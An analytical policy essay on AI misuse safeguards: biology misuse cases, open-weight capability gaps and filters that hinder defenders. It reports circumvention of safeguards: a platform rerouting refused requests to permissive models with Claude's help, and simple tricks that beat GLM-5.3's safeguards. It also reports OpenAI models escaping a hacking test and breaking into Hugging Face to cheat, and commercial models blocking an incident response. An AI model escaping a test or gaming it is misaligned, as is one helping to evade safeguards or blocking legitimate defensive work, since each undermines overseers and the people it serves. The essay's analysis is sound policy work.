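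The think tank CNAS proposes four similar criteria, but would have CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each jailbreak and test it on other companies' models. That would address the main problem in the Fable 5 episode, in which the public had to choose between the company's assessment and the government's. For now, Anthropic's scale covers only cyber jailbreaks. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* criticises the company's new reporting programme for a similar limit. Anyone can submit a cyber jailbreak and publish it later, but there is no equivalent programme for chemical or biological jailbreaks.

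### Five biology cases from 2026

Records of real use also provide evidence. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. All five involved people who had evaded the company's regional restrictions or otherwise hidden what they were doing.

In the first case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The investigation uncovered a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days and changed the platform so that requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change because the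 developer described the task as fixing excessive refusals.

The second case best supports classifiers. A researcher spent weeks planning work to adapt bird flu to mammals. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this subject, so all the exchanges took place on two of its weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these two models provided mainly clerical help.

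The classifiers did much less in the other three cases. In about an hour, Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The classifiers allowed it because the project aimed to weaken a virus. Two other researchers redesigned venoms and toxins largely without interruption, because Anthropic had built the classifiers to keep novices away from known weapons. Anthropic concluded that classifiers cannot reliably identify a user's intentions in such work, and that it also needs to verify users and retain data.

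These cases show that a provider can detect suspicious patterns that a filter misses, and that a blocked request can lead it to information that the request does not contain. They do not show that Anthropic stopped a weapon. The company says it is not claiming that the scientists intended harm, and that the cases are not evidence of an imminent threat. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar quoted in *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), said it was impossible to tell whether the research was connected to a state weapons programme. He noted that the pathogens were already public health threats, and that scientists might evade restrictions just to get the best tools.

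All five cases also involve working scientists, so they provide little evidence about novices, who are the main concern of the universal-jailbreak argument. Novices may have given up when the filters blocked them, or few may have tried. Even for the scientists, Anthropic cannot say how much harm it prevented without knowing what they did after Claude refused. Gounder notes that the company did not say whether the other model answered the chikungunya group's questions.

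## The case that these safeguards do little while open models exist

If a filter stops someone from using Claude to plan an attack, that person can try a model without a filter. David Sacks, the White House adviser involved in the Fable 5 dispute, sees no reason to restrict American models on tasks that Chinese models will do anyway. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI and is a prominent defender of open models, quotes Sacks with approval in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026).

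### How far behind open models are

The strength of this objection depends on how capable the best open model is. In July 2026, shortly before Moonshot was due to release the weights of Kimi K3, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested the model's hacking skills. One test used a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best US models reached 28.5. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, compared with six and seven times for the two strongest closed models. The network had no defenders, so a real one would be harder to attack.

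The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The leading models ran arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, on an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so on none. The testers had switched off the closed models' filters, so the difference is a fair measure of the capability those filters were keeping from the public that month.

Other researchers measure the gap by how long ago a closed model first matched today's best open one. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, four months behind on short hacking tasks and nearly seven months behind on long simulated attacks. In 2025 the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months. In *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) took the difference between short and long tasks as a sign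 that open models can look strong on narrow tests but generalise less well. He nevertheless thought the main news was that the gap was shrinking.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched the general ability of GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) gives more recent figures, based on an index that combines many tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November, and the gap had grown to 93 days by 3 December because no better open model had appeared. The latest estimate for hacking comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI, which examines Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

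| Source | Open model | Ability tested | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | General | about 6 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | General | 64 days at release |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo (December 2026) | General | 175 days at release |

The two hacking estimates use different tests, so they don't show that the gap has widened since June. They may also count from different dates. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe Epoch's result as a gap counted back from late October, when GLM-5.3 was already about two months old. That puts the other end of the gap in roughly April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model Anthropic knew of that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own.

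Anthropic's own researchers made the same comparison in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). They wrote that GLM-5.3 also has strong abilities of this kind, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has reason to stress the danger, but independent tests also found the model capable. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security firm Irregular saw it complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, a record for an open model but short of the leading models.

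An attacker doesn't need the best model if a weaker one is good enough. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 to attack six recent releases of the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes the code of a security fix before the update reaches users. GLM-5.3 worked backwards from the published fixes to the flaws and built an attack that could read a visitor's files and steal saved passwords as soon as a page loaded. The computing cost about $1,000. A filter on Claude removes very little of the danger from this kind of attack.

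Open models are also cheaper to run. UK AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model was less capable.

The size of the gap is uncertain in biology, the main concern behind Anthropic's classifiers, and it would be a mistake to assume it matches the four to seven months found in hacking. UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its results. The general indexes are a poor substitute, because a developer can remove dangerous biology from a model's training data without much effect on its overall score.

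### What a delay is worth

Defenders of the safeguards can accept that open models will catch up and still value the months before they do. A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows what the benefit depends on:

attacks prevented = attempts per month × share blocked × advantage of the guarded model × months the advantage lasts.

Suppose ten people a month seriously attempt an attack with a model's help. The best open model gives each of them a 10% chance of success, and the closed model would give them 30% without its filter. The filter blocks 95% of them, and those it blocks all turn to the open model. The filter then prevents 10 × 0.95 × 0.20, or 1.9, successful attacks a month. That adds up to 11.4 attacks if the closed model keeps this lead for six months, and 5.7 if it keeps it for three. Blocking 99% raises the six-month figure only to 11.9. Once the open model also gives attackers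 a 30% chance, even a perfect filter no longer prevents any successful attacks.

In this example, at least once the classifiers are good, improving them matters less than how large the closed models' lead is and how long it lasts. Even a lead of a few months can be large. Kimi K3 was only months behind the closed models, but they beat it by 20 to 0 on the hardest part of the Chrome test because they had just made an unusually big jump. Closed labs also renew their lead by releasing stronger models, although a filter restricts access to each ability only until an open model acquires it.

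In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy specialist Helen Toner bases a policy on the difference between tracking the most advanced models and keeping a fixed ability away from everyone. She argues that tracking is feasible because training these models takes enormous amounts of computing. Keeping a fixed ability away from everyone is much harder, because the cost of reproducing it falls quickly. Something that required a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later, she writes. A government that tried to stop the spread permanently would have to watch more and more people, with less and less success.

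Toner calls the time between the first model with a dangerous ability and that ability becoming widely available an adaptation buffer. During this period, society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. She suggests helping the operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure rework their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment, though she stresses that she is not an expert in either field. She also wants to lengthen the buffer by predicting dangerous abilities earlier and keeping the current practice of holding the strongest models back from open release for months or years.

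The calculation above leaves out this preparation. An attacker who can wait six months will have the same tool then, so a filter only postpones the attack unless somebody uses the time to make it harder. In cybersecurity, defenders have made some use of the time. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing, and Fasano and colleagues say these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. But the vulnerabilities still have to be fixed, and the Firefox experiment shows that even a finished fix can help attackers until users install it.

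Toner thinks the buffers may be too short for society to adapt in time if AI advances very fast or if several new dangers arrive together. She claims only that using the delay well is a better bet than trying to make it permanent.

### When filters block defenders

The second complaint is that safeguards hinder people trying to prevent harm. The security specialist Katie Moussouris made this complaint during the Fable 5 dispute, and a more concrete example followed a month later.

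Hugging Face, which hosts open models and data sets, announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious data set ran code on one of the company's machines, and the agent then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company's monitoring, which uses language models, detected the intrusion. The security team needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions to work out what had happened.

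The team first tried leading models on commercial services, but the services blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours work that would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept stolen passwords from leaving the team's systems.

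The attacker turned out to be a set of OpenAI's models. OpenAI says they got access to the internet during a test of their hacking skills, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions, and broke in to cheat on the test. Ng saw the episode as a reversal of the usual story that open models are dangerous and closed ones are safe. Closed models had launched the attack, other closed models had refused to help Hugging Face, and an open model had helped. He concluded that open models make cyber defence easier and so increase safety.

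Ng is right that the filters got in the way, but the rest of his conclusion is less well supported. OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test, which filters on customers' requests were never meant to prevent. The attack is also weak evidence about whether open models help defenders more than attackers, since both can download them, and the model that broke into Firefox is the successor to the one that helped Hugging Face. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other companies to have a capable model ready on their own hardware before an incident.

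Providers have tried to reduce the problem by vetting users. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, another DeepLearning.AI article, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of exploiting software. Anthropic also runs a verification programme that gives life scientists looser biology filters. Vetting is sensible for a large company or a university, but it is less help to a small firm that has never applied and discovers an intrusion on a Saturday. A researcher whom the provider will not approve can only use an open model.

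The August update to Fable 5's biology classifier was mainly for doctors, students and people who want to understand a lab result or a symptom. Anthropic still diverts questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and admits that Fable 5 is therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company defends the original, very broad filter by saying that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months.

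Further tuning of the classifier can't fully remove the conflict, because an intruder's commands look the same whether the intruder or the victim pastes them in. For professional users, vetting therefore matters more than the classifier's accuracy.

### Protecting society instead of the model

Some critics would put the effort into societal resilience instead. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in their November 2026 essay *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call it the most neglected defence against AI risks. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that trying to stop dangerous models from spreading is brittle because everything depends on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads the defences across society. According to the essay, governments are reluctant to invest in resilience partly because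 it is easier to justify interfering with a few AI companies than with society at large.

The argument for adaptation predates the current open models. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) defined adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given AI capability once it has spread to a given extent. They argued that controlling which systems people build becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it also obstructs good uses. They wanted adaptation to complement such controls, not replace them.

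A related argument concerns marginal risk, the harm a model makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools, given existing defences. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues assessed open models this way in their 2024 paper *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, and found too little research to determine how much risk they added for most kinds of misuse. By the same reasoning, money spent on blocking answers that are freely available elsewhere would probably do more good if spent on DNA screening.

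Some harms leave society little time to respond. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers within days. If someone released a contagious virus, scientists would have to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine while the virus spread, and each step can take months. Preventing the first attack therefore matters more in biology than in most of cybersecurity, and a filter that only delays it by a year might still be worthwhile.

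AI may also weaken the defences that the critics favour. Screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences is a good example of resilience, because suppliers can do it whichever model the customer used. But in one SecureBio test, a model must design fragments of viral DNA that get past screening and can still be assembled afterwards. In April 2026 a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 did well on the set of tasks that includes this one and, like other leading models, beat the typical human expert. With OpenAI's biology filter switched off for the test, it at least partly refused the screening task only 23% of the time. Suppliers will need to improve their screening, and until they do, filters on the models also protect it.

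### Whether AI helps novices in the laboratory

All of these arguments assume that a language model would be a real help to someone making a weapon. The best evidence against this comes from a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One could use the internet, and the other could also use language models current in the summer of 2025. Both groups attempted a series of laboratory tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic code.

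Four people (5.2%) in the group with language models completed the core series, against five (6.6%) in the group without, which is too few to rule out a considerable effect in either direction. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may have given beginners modest help, but almost all of them still failed to complete the core series.

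A second trial, reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), had a very different result. Zhang and colleagues gave novices problems to solve at a computer. Those with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts also took. Nearly 90% of those with models said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The obvious explanation for the difference between the two trials is that models are good at supplying knowledge but much less good at supplying the manual skill and patience that laboratory work requires.

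Models have improved since the laboratory trial. A pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52% on SecureBio's test of practical virology, higher than every human expert who had taken it. The test has 322 questions on problems such as why an experiment failed. Anthropic's assessment of Fable 5's biological abilities also suggests that models have improved. Neither result comes from observing beginners in a laboratory, so they can't refute the trial's findings, but they are a reason not to rely on the trial for models released a year later.

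SecureBio's three virologists and microbiologists also spent about 22 hours questioning GPT-5.5. It tended to discuss dangerous subjects in general terms and withhold practical details, which they thought would limit its value to novices. They were more concerned about experienced scientists, because the model could help them choose a line of research or spot a bottleneck. If they are right, trials with beginners test the people whom AI helps least.

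The claim that AI gives attackers little help is hard to reconcile with the claim that they will use an open model instead. If no model helps much, filters are a waste of effort, but releasing the weights is also harmless. Filters on closed models also achieve little if open models help a great deal, but in that case the open releases are themselves the problem.

### From the objection to limits on open releases

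Some people accept that attackers will go to open models and conclude that those models need restrictions. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the launch of GLM-5.3 by publicly warning about open models whose hacking skills are near the best available. Fasano and colleagues say GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do, though they grant that defenders also benefit. Ng regards such warnings as lobbying by companies that want to hold back cheaper competitors. These companies have an obvious commercial motive, but UK AISI, which sells no models, also calls the release of highly capable hacking models a persistent and irreversible risk. It recommends combining measures in training, safeguards, auditing and access, and says that none guarantees safety.

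Developers have tried two measures milder than a ban. Moonshot cut hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, with the limited effect described earlier. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated it, then released them under a licence that lets anyone use and modify the model. That two-week adaptation buffer is enough to warn a few software makers about particular flaws, but hospitals and power companies take far longer to replace old systems.

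By Raschka's measure, the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, trails the leading closed models by about six months, and the best Chinese one trails them by about three. A legal limit that covered only American developers would therefore leave attackers with the strongest open model they have now. It would also take the most capable American one away from companies that, like Hugging Face, want to run a model on their own machines.
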